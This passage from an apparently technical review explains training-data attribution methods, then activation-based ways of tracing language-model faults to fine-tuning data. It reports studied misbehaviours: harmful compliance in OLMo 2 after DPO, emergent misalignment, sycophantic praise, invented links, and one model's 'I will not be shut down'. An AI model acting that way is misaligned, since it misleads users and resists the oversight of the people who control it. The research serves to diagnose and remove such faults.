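Without H⁻¹, this would be the plain product of two gradients, which was 3 for the snow cat's (2, −1) and a training photo's (1, −1). The inverse Hessian matters for rare examples. Suppose the curvature is 1 for the first parameter but only 0.1 for the second, because few training photos depend on the second. Then H⁻¹ g_z is (1, −10) and the product rises to 12. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' resistance to the removal of z. A photo of a rare kind often depends on parameters that few other photos constrain, so there is little resistance to its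 removal and it can get a large score.

The Hessian is also the main obstacle. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries, and inverting it takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the parameter count. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating s = H⁻¹ g_q through repeated multiplication of the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication, when computed on a single example, takes about as long as computing a gradient. They can then reuse s for every training photo, since each score is s · g_z / n.

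The derivation also assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that training has reached. Neural networks usually don't meet these assumptions, and the curvature of their loss can be negative in some directions. In that case, Koh and Liang add a small constant, known as damping, to the curvature so that it can be inverted reliably. Experiments are needed to check how closely the resulting scores match actual retraining.

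### A model with a single number

We can check the formula by hand when the model is a single number θ, fitted to 90 points at 0 (group A) and 10 points at 10 (group B). The loss on a point y is ½(y − θ)². Training sets θ to the mean, so the model predicts 1, and its loss on each B point is ½ · 9² = 40.5.

The gradient at a point is θ − y, which is 1 for an A point and −9 for a B point. The Hessian is 1. For a test point in B, the score of an A point is therefore (1/100) · (−9) · 1 = −0.09, and the score of a B point is (1/100) · (−9) · (−9) = 0.81. The formula for adding a point is the formula for removing one with the opposite sign. The table compares these predictions with the results of refitting the model.

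| Change to the training data | Predicted change in loss on B | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one A point | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Remove one B point | +0.81 | +0.82 |
| Add one B point | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| Add ten B points | −8.1 | −7.0 |
| Add 90 B points | −72.9 | −29.3 |
| Remove all 90 A points | −8.1 | −40.5 |

The formula is very accurate for single points. It correctly shows that B needs more data, and that adding one B point would help about nine times as much as removing one A point. For large groups, it can underestimate or overestimate the effect. Removing all of A lets the model predict 10 and reduces the loss on B to zero, which is five times the predicted improvement. Adding 90 B points has less than half the predicted effect. The predicted drop of 72.9 is impossible, since the loss starts at 40.5 and can't go below zero.

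The sums fail because each score measures the effect of removing one point while all the others stay in the training set. Once only ten A points are left, removing one more lowers the loss on B by 1.28, about 14 times as much as removing the first.

Two other features of this example carry over to larger models. First, the 100 scores add up to zero (90 × −0.09 + 10 × 0.81) because the training gradients cancel at the minimum. The scores can rank the training examples, but their total can't show that there are too few training examples. Second, the scores assume that the form of the model is fixed. Here, any change that improves the fit on B worsens it on A, but a model with one number for each group would fit all 100 points exactly.

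### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang tried the method on a gap they had created. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four remaining children were readmitted patients. The model trained on the reduced data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

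Inspecting the model's parameters did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked children. The researchers picked one misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that error. The four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted helped the prediction, and the other three harmed it. Using a related formula that estimates the effect of altering a training input, the researchers traced much of this influence to the feature that marked children.

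This is a strong result because the scores picked four records out of thousands from a single error, with no hint that age mattered. But the scores would have looked much the same if the three readmitted children had been mislabeled. To conclude that children were missing, a developer would have to notice that four is very few, or know that three readmissions in four is far too many. The experiment also mixed two causes, since removing 20 children left few in the data and raised the readmission rate among them from 12.5% to 75%.

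### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run that actually took place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit a training photo z with the fall in the loss on q at every step that used z. For small steps this comes to

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_t η_t · g_q(t) · g_z(t)

where t runs over those steps, η_t is the step size and both gradients use the parameters at step t. If the exact changes in loss replace the gradient products, and each step uses one example, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on q during training. Recomputing every step would be too slow, so the practical version sums over a few saved copies of the model, or checkpoints. It needs one gradient per example at each checkpoint. In the single-number model, one checkpoint at the end of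 training gives each A point −9η and each B point 81η. The ratio matches that of the influence function because the curvature is 1.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and studies how the model changes during training, rather than measuring the effect of removing an example. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain near-copies. If two training photos are almost identical, removing either one changes little because the model can still learn from the other, so a measure based on removal makes both look unimportant. TracIn assigns influence to both. However, it doesn't estimate how training on different data would change the model.

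The choice of checkpoints also affects the influence scores. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top of the ranking held more mislabelled deer and frogs at one early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

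Datamodels take the opposite approach and retrain on an enormous scale. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets of a training set and recorded how each network did on a given test photo. Their measure was the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of training photos in the subset:

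predicted margin = w₀ + Σ_i w_i · [1 if photo i is in the subset, otherwise 0]

The weight w_i is the attribution score of training photo i. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ·Σ|w_i|. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, based on the assumption that each prediction depends on a small part of the data. For CIFAR-10, each test photo has its own formula with 50,000 weights.

To estimate these weights, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds on one fast graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them needs about a week to train them all. The same networks can be reused for every test photo. Even so, training so many networks is infeasible for any model that takes days to train.

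In return, datamodels don't depend on gradients, curvature or a perfect minimum. But they are most reliable for subsets like those used to fit them. Suppose someone repeatedly fits the single-number model to 50 of its 100 points. Weights of 0.2 for each B point and 0 for each A point then predict the fitted number exactly, whichever 50 points are chosen. For the ten B points alone, the same weights predict 2, but the fitted number is 10. Ilyas and colleagues found that the best subset size for fitting a datamodel depended on the kind of removal it had to predict.

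TRAK tries to get similar scores from far fewer models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, begin by approximating the network near its final parameters with a linear model. The inputs of this linear model are the gradients of the network's output, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. This reduces the problem to logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. The gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix to get much shorter lists, φ, whose products with each other stay nearly the same. For one network, the score of training photo i for test photo q is

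φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i)

where Φ stacks the short lists of all the training photos and p_i is the probability that the network gives to photo i's correct label. The small matrix ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian. The last factor shrinks the scores of training photos that the network already classifies with confidence.

TRAK then averages the two parts of this formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance. Finally, it moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. In Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK was nearly as accurate as datamodels and used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

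### Attributing an error to absent data

All of these methods score only examples in the training data, so they can miss gaps left by absent examples. Suppose we remove the ten B points from the single-number model's training data, leaving 90 A points at 0. The model then predicts 0, and its loss on B is 50. Every A point has a gradient of zero, so every influence score is exactly zero. These scores are correct, since removing any one A point and refitting would change nothing, but they don't reveal that the B points are missing.

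With a real network, the scores would not all be zero, but they could still be misleading. If the pet classifier was trained without photos of hairless cats and labels one "dog", the most harmful training photos might be those of short-haired dogs. Those photos may have produced the error, but a developer who acted on the scores would remove them instead of adding the photos of hairless cats that the classifier needs.

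One reply is to score new examples before adding them. The influence formula only requires a gradient, and any labelled photo has one, whether or not it was in the training set. *CUPID* (2025), which applies influence functions to training data for robots, calls this "add-one-in influence":

change in loss on q from adding z ≈ −(1/n) · g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

For the model with 90 points at 0, a candidate B point gets a score of −(1/90) · (−10) · (−10) = −1.11, and the true change is −1.09. Scoring an example of the missing data therefore reveals a gap that the scores of the existing examples did not show. *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?* (2025) extends the calculation to adding a set of points. TracIn can also score candidates, as if the model had trained on them at each checkpoint.

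Developers often look for candidates in a pool of unlabelled photos, but a photo's gradient depends on its label. A photo of a cat in snow would help the classifier if labelled "cat" and harm it if labelled "dog". *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) therefore averages a candidate's influence over its possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can't simply come from the failing classifier, because with the usual loss, −ln p, the average would then be zero for every candidate. Suppose the classifier gives the cat in snow a probability of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog". The gradient for the label "cat" is then proportional to 0.9 and the gradient for "dog" to −0.1, so the average is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

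Another option is to compute a candidate's influence under each possible label and keep the most beneficial label, as Xiao and Liu (2024) do in *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation*. They tested this with logistic regression on nine datasets, starting from 300 labelled examples and adding ten more in each of ten rounds. When they added the selected examples with their true labels, overall accuracy was higher than with random selection on six datasets, equal on one and lower on two. An earlier method, which chose examples by treating the model's own prediction as the label, did worse than random selection on five of the nine.

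Accuracy was highest on all nine datasets when Xiao and Liu kept the labels their formula picked, some of which were false. This may be useful for training, but it complicates the diagnosis, because an example that helps only with a false label does not show that the model lacked examples of that kind. In regression, a label can be any number, so it isn't possible to try them all. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) instead scores points after somebody has measured them, and uses the results to decide which selection strategies to favour next.

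Scoring candidates thus narrows the question from what is missing to which of the available examples would help. If no photo in the pool shows a hairless cat, the scores won't reveal a need for one. The method works best when slice discovery or a knowledgeable person has already provided an idea of what to look for.

### Scoring whole groups

A developer usually wants to know about the influence of a kind of photo or a source of data rather than a single photo. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) adds that a single example's influence may not be meaningful in a very large dataset, since removing one example out of billions is unlikely to change the model measurably. Its method divides the training set into groups and computes one gradient for each group instead of one for each example, which made existing attribution methods up to 10 to 50 times faster.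 The method can also measure influence on more than one prediction at a time. For example, the developer of a chest X-ray model could score each hospital's data by its effect on the average loss on X-rays of women.

For influence functions, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so it has the same kind of error as the worked example. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) measured this error for logistic regression on five datasets. The test used 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and many of the groups were made up of similar examples. The summed scores put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true effects of removing them, but generally underestimated the size of those effects. For added data, the paper reports that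 summed scores generally overestimate the effect. The single-number model shows the same pattern. A developer who used summed scores to decide how many snow photos to collect would therefore tend to overestimate how much the photos would help.

They also explain much of the error. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a group also removes its share of the curvature. In the single-number model, summing the scores of the A points gives a predicted rise of 0.9 in the fitted number. Removing A leaves only a tenth of the curvature, and dividing 0.9 by 0.1 gives the true rise of 9. This correction was accurate on most of the datasets they tested, but it requires a new matrix inverse for every group.

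Other researchers have tried to account for how training examples interact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up the scores of individual examples ignores interactions and can count near-duplicates several times. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. *Integrated Influence* (2025) adds up effects along a path from an uninformative baseline dataset to the real one, much as Integrated Gradients follows a path from a black image to a photo.

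Another approach is to approximate the retrained model itself. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) do this in *GUDA* for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. To estimate how much a group of training images contributed to a generated picture, they fine-tune the full model to behave as if it had never been trained on the group, then compare how well the two models account for the picture. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group in turn.

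Even an exact group effect describes only the data a model already has. Removing all ten B points from the original single-number model's training data raises the loss on B by 9.5, while adding ten more lowers it by 7.0. A developer could reasonably guess the second figure from the first only by assuming that the benefit of extra data shrinks gradually and that the new points would resemble the old. If removing half of the snow photos barely changes the error rate in snow, the remaining half may already be enough, or the classifier may have failed to learn from any of them.

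### Dependence on very few examples

The effect of removing an existing example can also indicate how much adding similar ones would help. In the single-number model, removing one B point hurts almost exactly as much as adding one helps. If a network gets a test photo right only because of one particular training photo, the rest of the dataset probably contains few similar photos, and adding more would probably help.

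Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, searched for such cases in standard image collections. They were testing a theory that natural data include many rare kinds of thing, some with a single representative in the training set, and that a network has to memorise these representatives to do well on new examples of the same kind. They define the influence of training photo i on test photo j as

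P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Estimating this for every training photo separately would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in a hundred classes. Each subset contained 70% of the training set, so for any given photo there were roughly 2,800 networks that had trained on it and 1,200 that had not. Comparing the two sets of networks gives the influence of every photo from the same training runs.

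The researchers then looked for pairs of training and test photos in the same class where including the training photo raised the chance of a correct answer on the test photo by at least 15 percentage points. They also required the network to have memorised the training photo, meaning that it was at least 25 points more likely to label the photo correctly when the photo was in the training data. In CIFAR-100, 888 test photos (8.9% of the test set) had at least one such training photo, and 774 had exactly one. In ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, 1,462 test photos (2.9%) had at least one, and 1,298 had exactly one. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, only 33 test images had any.

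They checked the CIFAR-100 result by retraining without the influential photos, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the affected test photos fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the affected photos accounted for nearly all of that drop. This is direct evidence that some correct predictions depend on very few examples, and that those examples matter little for anything else.

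Ilyas and colleagues measured dependence differently, using datamodels to look for the smallest set of training photos whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test photo on average. For a fifth of the 300 CIFAR-10 test photos they examined, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training photos was enough. Retraining without the identified photos produced the error in over 90% of all 300 cases.

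Strong dependence can have causes other than scarcity. In Feldman and Zhang's results, influences above 40 percentage points almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken in the same session, which means that part of the test set had leaked into the training set. More than 80% of the influences were below that level, and most of those came from separate photos of similar things. A test photo may also depend on few examples because it is ambiguous and the network only just gets it right.

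Mislabelled photos can also be mistaken for rare ones. A network can fit a mislabelled photo only by memorising it, so the photo has a large influence on its own loss, as a photo of a rare animal does. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with wrong labels, the top fifth of Garima and colleagues' ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled photos. Feldman and Zhang also require a training photo to help with a test photo, which makes this confusion less likely because a wrong label rarely helps the network classify another photo correctly.

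A prediction's weak dependence on individual training examples does not show that there is enough data. If the data includes two similar photos of a hairless cat, removing either one may barely change the prediction, because the other is enough. Dependence can also be weak because the data has no such photos.

Faster approximations may also miss the rare examples. Feldman and Zhang tried training one full network and then refitting only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This method found only 38 memorised photos in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 for full retraining, because most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

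## Finding gaps from a language model's activations

Influence scores take a lot of computation for language models, which have billions of parameters. Developers of these models also tend to ask about habits, such as flattering users, that appear in many differently worded answers. Answering such questions with activations takes less computation, because the model produces activations whenever it processes text. A developer can represent both a habit and a training example by their activations and measure how well the two match.

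A language model takes in text as pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. Developers train it first on a huge collection of text and then on smaller datasets that shape its behaviour as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Most research that uses activations to match behaviour to data concerns these smaller datasets, because they are small enough for researchers to change and then retrain the model.

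The best argument for using activations is that they can capture what differently worded texts have in common. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that attribution from a single output often returns training examples that merely share words with it. A pattern of activations averaged over many answers depends less on the wording of any one answer. Developers can also use activations to examine a dataset before training on it, then check their conclusions by retraining.

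### Probes and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model has a separate list of activations for every token. Averaging over the tokens of a response gives a single list, a. To build a simple probe for flattery, a developer collects flattering and neutral answers and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average a(flattering) − average a(neutral)

The score of a new text with activations a is v · a. For example, suppose there are only two activations and the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v is (3, −1). A text with activations (3, 1) scores 8, and one with (1, 3) scores 0. To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, the developer can add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which is known as steering. If the model's answers become more flattering, the direction influences flattery and isn't only correlated with it.

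A probe requires someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into many features without being told what to look for. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a standard version:

z = max(0, xW) and x̂ = zWᵀ

Here x is a list of activations, z is a much longer list of features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training chooses the matrix W to minimise

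|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ|z_i|

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then use the passages that activate a feature most to work out what it represents. In one autoencoder, Li, Wu and colleagues found a feature for questions about robbery and another for the word "According".

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give wrong health information and had also become harmful on unrelated topics (emergent misalignment). They sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts, estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad ones, and then steered models with the top features. The feature with the largest effect on a model that was not misaligned was most active on heated political writing. It was also the strongest feature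 in a second study, of undue agreement with users. This method finds a cause inside the model but does not trace it to the training data.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, goes a step further and traces a failure to the training data. It was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Xiao and Aranguri examined OLMo 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters from the research institute Ai2, which released the versions from before and after DPO. The earlier version refused harmful requests, but the later version often complied if the request included an instruction about format. For example, the later version always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request set a limit of 50 words. Nobody had planted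 this fault, so it is a more realistic test than most.

To represent the fault, they ran both versions' responses through the earlier version and compared the activations:

b = average over prompts of [a(later version's response) − a(earlier version's response)]

The average covered 150 prompts on which only the later version complied, and only when the prompt contained a format instruction. Each training pair i has a vector of its own:

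d_i = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones:

score_i = (b · d_i) / (|b| · |d_i|)

If b is (3, −1) and d_i is (2, −1), the score is 0.99. Swapping the pair's labels changes d_i to (−2, 1) and the score to −0.99. The score depends on the labels, unlike plain closeness between embeddings.

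The researchers read the ranking and found that it made sense. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response carried out a crude or mocking request and the rejected response declined, while in the five lowest, the accepted response declined. Steering the earlier version with b made it comply with harmful requests that had a format instruction, but hardly changed its responses to harmful requests without one. This is good evidence that b represented this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

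Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO from the earlier version of the model, and tested the results on 120 prompts from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels of those pairs reduced it by 78%, with slightly worse performance in mathematics, though swapping also teaches the model to refuse. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing all pairs with a response from the four ranked most problematic reduced the rate by 84%. However, Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of ranking these source models, and each gave a different set of four, so the result does not clearly identify which four were most problematic.

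They compared their ranking with two others. One used a language model to judge how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one, and the other compared gradients. The probe ranking worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs. Once they had built the probe, scoring the dataset took 12 hours on one processor and cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. But the other two methods did better when they removed the fewest pairs, so those methods might suit a developer who wants to read the few worst examples instead of discarding 8% of the dataset.

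As a control, the researchers also removed equal numbers of pairs at random. The 63% figure is relative to the full dataset, so it includes any change caused just by having less data.

The fault in OLMo 2 mostly reflects data that was in the training set. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that this data was systematically mislabelled. Another language model had used a scoring guide to choose the accepted responses, and it may have scored harmful answers that followed the format above refusals. The dataset also contained many pairs that taught refusal. In a separate analysis, they clustered prompts and training pairs by similarity and found one cluster where the later version complied with harmful requests even though the matching pairs rewarded refusal. More pairs of that kind might have helped, but the ranking can't show whether there were too few.

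### Attributing a concept instead of an output

Kowal and colleagues combine a probe with an influence function. Instead of the change in loss on one output, Concept Influence estimates how a training example z changes the activation of a concept v on a test prompt x:

change in v · a(x) from adding z ≈ −(1/n) · g_v · H⁻¹ g_z

where g_v is the gradient of v · a(x) with respect to the parameters. The vector v can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

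They also derive cheaper methods from this formula. They first drop the curvature H. They then assume that whatever training on z does to the activations for z, it also does to the activations for x. All that remains is how strongly training on z pushes its own activations along v. If y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the answer the model would have given, a rough estimate of this push is

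v · [a(y) − a(y′)]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the plain probe score v · a(y). Xiao and Aranguri's method has a similar form but uses the rejected response in place of y′.

The assumption about z and x is drastic, since the developer often wants to know whether training on one text affects behaviour on another. But the methods are fast. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds (not including computing H⁻¹), the difference score took 142 and the plain probe score took 57.

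Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how "evil" the new model's answers were. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The methods that need little compute did well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. On the mathematical mistakes, the plain probe score sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples, as expected if the assumption did not hold.

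The choice of query can change which training examples are linked to an answer. In response to one test prompt about revenge, the model recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence linked it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

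The ranking of the methods changed on a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning a model on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples rated safest by the plain probe score gave the best result of any method, with an instruction-following score of 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. Since even the worst "evil" score was low, this test provides little evidence about serious faults.

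How harmful a text looks is an imperfect guide to its effect on a model, so having a language model read the training data does not make these methods unnecessary. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores, which came from gradients, worked best on the model that had produced them and transferred only partly to others, so an example's effect seems to depend on the model as well as the text.

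*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses activations without choosing a concept. Like datamodels, it infers the influence of each training example from the effects of many subsets, but it avoids retraining. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the model's output, computed from the activations, that imitates further training on that subset. It then measures how much each correction changes the loss on a test text and fits influence scores to these changes, with the same kind of penalty that datamodels use to push most scores to zero.

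On a model with 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE's predictions of the effects of training on different subsets had a correlation of 0.17 with the actual effects, compared with 0.13 for the best rival. A correlation of 0.17 is still too weak to trust the score of a single example. When a model continued a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be shut down", the top-ranked training text was advice for contractors during a US government shutdown. The ranking may reflect little more than the word "shutdown". Like the earlier attribution methods, STRIDE can't point to examples missing from the training set.

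### Behaviours that filtering hardly changes

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got much less encouraging results. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that fine-tuning had strengthened, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples using influence functions, probes, a language model as judge, and a variant of Goodfire's activation method, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones, though refusal was a clear exception.

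Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. A model trained only on coding problems still showed most of the behaviours.

The methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, used each method to remove half of the mixture, and measured how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers.

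| Examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7 |
| Random half | 13.9 |
| Top half by influence function | 12.2 |
| Top half by activation method | 6.1 |
| Top half by probe | 2.7 |
| Top half by language-model judge | 0.0 |

Attribution worked here because a distinct set of examples caused the behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the other behaviours in an earlier stage of training, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text brought them out. If so, no search of the fine-tuning data could have found their source. The experiment used only about 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset, so larger runs may give different results. The language-model judge's success also suggests that activations may add nothing to reading the text when bad examples are easy to recognise.

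### Predicting a behaviour before training

All the methods so far start from a known behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to predict what a model will learn from preference data, including behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the same research for developers, and the company is building the method into a product. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 had assembled for another model, OLMo 3.

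The method first groups features that tend to be active together, such as those that indicate a refusal. It also groups the training pairs by topic, using the features that are active in either response, so the grouping doesn't depend on which response the dataset prefers. For each pair and each feature group R, it then computes

u = (1/|R|) · [number of features active in the accepted response − number active in the rejected response]

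If the refusal group has ten features, with one active in the accepted response and six in the rejected one, u is −0.5. The last step subtracts the average u outside a topic from the average inside it. If u for the refusal group averages −0.3 for crime stories and −0.05 for everything else, the difference is −0.25, and the method predicts that training will make refusals rarer for crime stories. The subtraction is needed because accepted responses may activate more features just by being longer.

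A second version starts from groups of similar prompts and can find narrower effects. To check both, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's responses changed. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes, and the second's accounted for 58%. These figures are impressive, but the prompts came from Dolci and the same autoencoder measured both the predictions and the outcomes. Separate safety tests supported one of the main predictions, that DPO on Dolci would make models more willing to answer harmful requests.

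The more surprising discoveries came from small groups of pairs. After DPO, the model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and it gave invented web links to people who asked for help with sensitive problems. Another group had requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The accepted responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. A developer would be unlikely to write a test for this in advance, so it is perhaps the best example of what the method adds.

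Repair was less successful. The researchers changed the reward in training, which made models refuse harmful requests more often while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. They also tried to prevent four of the narrow behaviours, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not stop the model from learning to write it, and the researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. As with the behaviours Rosser and Lee studied, the relevant data may have come from a stage the method had not searched.

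Other groups have made similar predictions. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) used activation differences on DPO pairs to predict how training would change the values of a version of OLMo 3, with a rank correlation of 0.74. *From Data to Behavior* adds a dataset's average activations to those of a model that has not yet trained on it, then looks for biases in the output. This takes about a fifth of the computing power of fine-tuning. Ai2 (2026) points out that research like Goodfire's depends on access to the training data and intermediate versions of a model, which few outsiders have for commercial models.

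### Goblins in ChatGPT

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a fault by making some training responses mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts, and several changes to training greatly reduced this. The goblins refer to a real case, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and later models used the word even more. OpenAI's researchers noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably because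 training rewarded it and because later fine-tuning data included text that earlier models had written.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the same habit. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison of models trained with and without the reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial. The cause was an excess rather than a gap. OpenAI's account mentions word counts and reward scores but no activations. Those were enough because anybody can find this habit by searching for "goblin". A keyword search won't find flattery about physics, so activations are more likely to be useful there.

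### Features that the data never activates

*Less is Enough* deals directly with missing data. Li, Wu and colleagues compare a small seed dataset with a large collection of text related to the task, which they call the anchor. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold δ. A language model reads descriptions of the features and decides which ones are relevant to the task. The missing features are then

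F_missing = relevant features active somewhere in the anchor − relevant features active somewhere in the seed data

Coverage is the share of the anchor's relevant features that a dataset activates. If the anchor activates 100 relevant features and the seed data activates 70 of them, coverage is 70% and 30 features are missing.

For each missing feature, the algorithm prompts a language model to write a few texts from the feature's description. It then prompts the language model to write more, using one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly as a guide. It keeps the new texts that activate the feature above the threshold and adds the strongest to the training data. For the robbery feature, one generated text was a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour.

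In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the score for detecting toxic requests from a baseline of 39.0 to 62.6, compared with 58.8 for the best rival way of generating data. This score combines the share of toxic requests the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy at judging which of two responses is better rose from 62.9% to 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. Across datasets from different methods, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the toxicity score.

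More coverage usually means more examples, so the researchers also fixed the total at 200 texts and varied the share of missing features that those texts covered. Performance still rose with coverage. When they held coverage constant, increasing the number of texts to 200 helped only a little. This is evidence that variety matters more than volume here. But any new examples might help, so the evidence would be stronger with a comparison in which the same number of new texts covered features that the seed data already activated.

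An inactive feature is weak evidence of a gap in the model's original training data, because the method compares only the seed data and the anchor. If a model has a feature for robbery, its training data probably included text about robbery, so the feature's absence from the seed data suggests that the new dataset omits something the model was already trained on. As with the beavers, a subject missing from all of the model's training might have no feature of its own, so the method could not list it.

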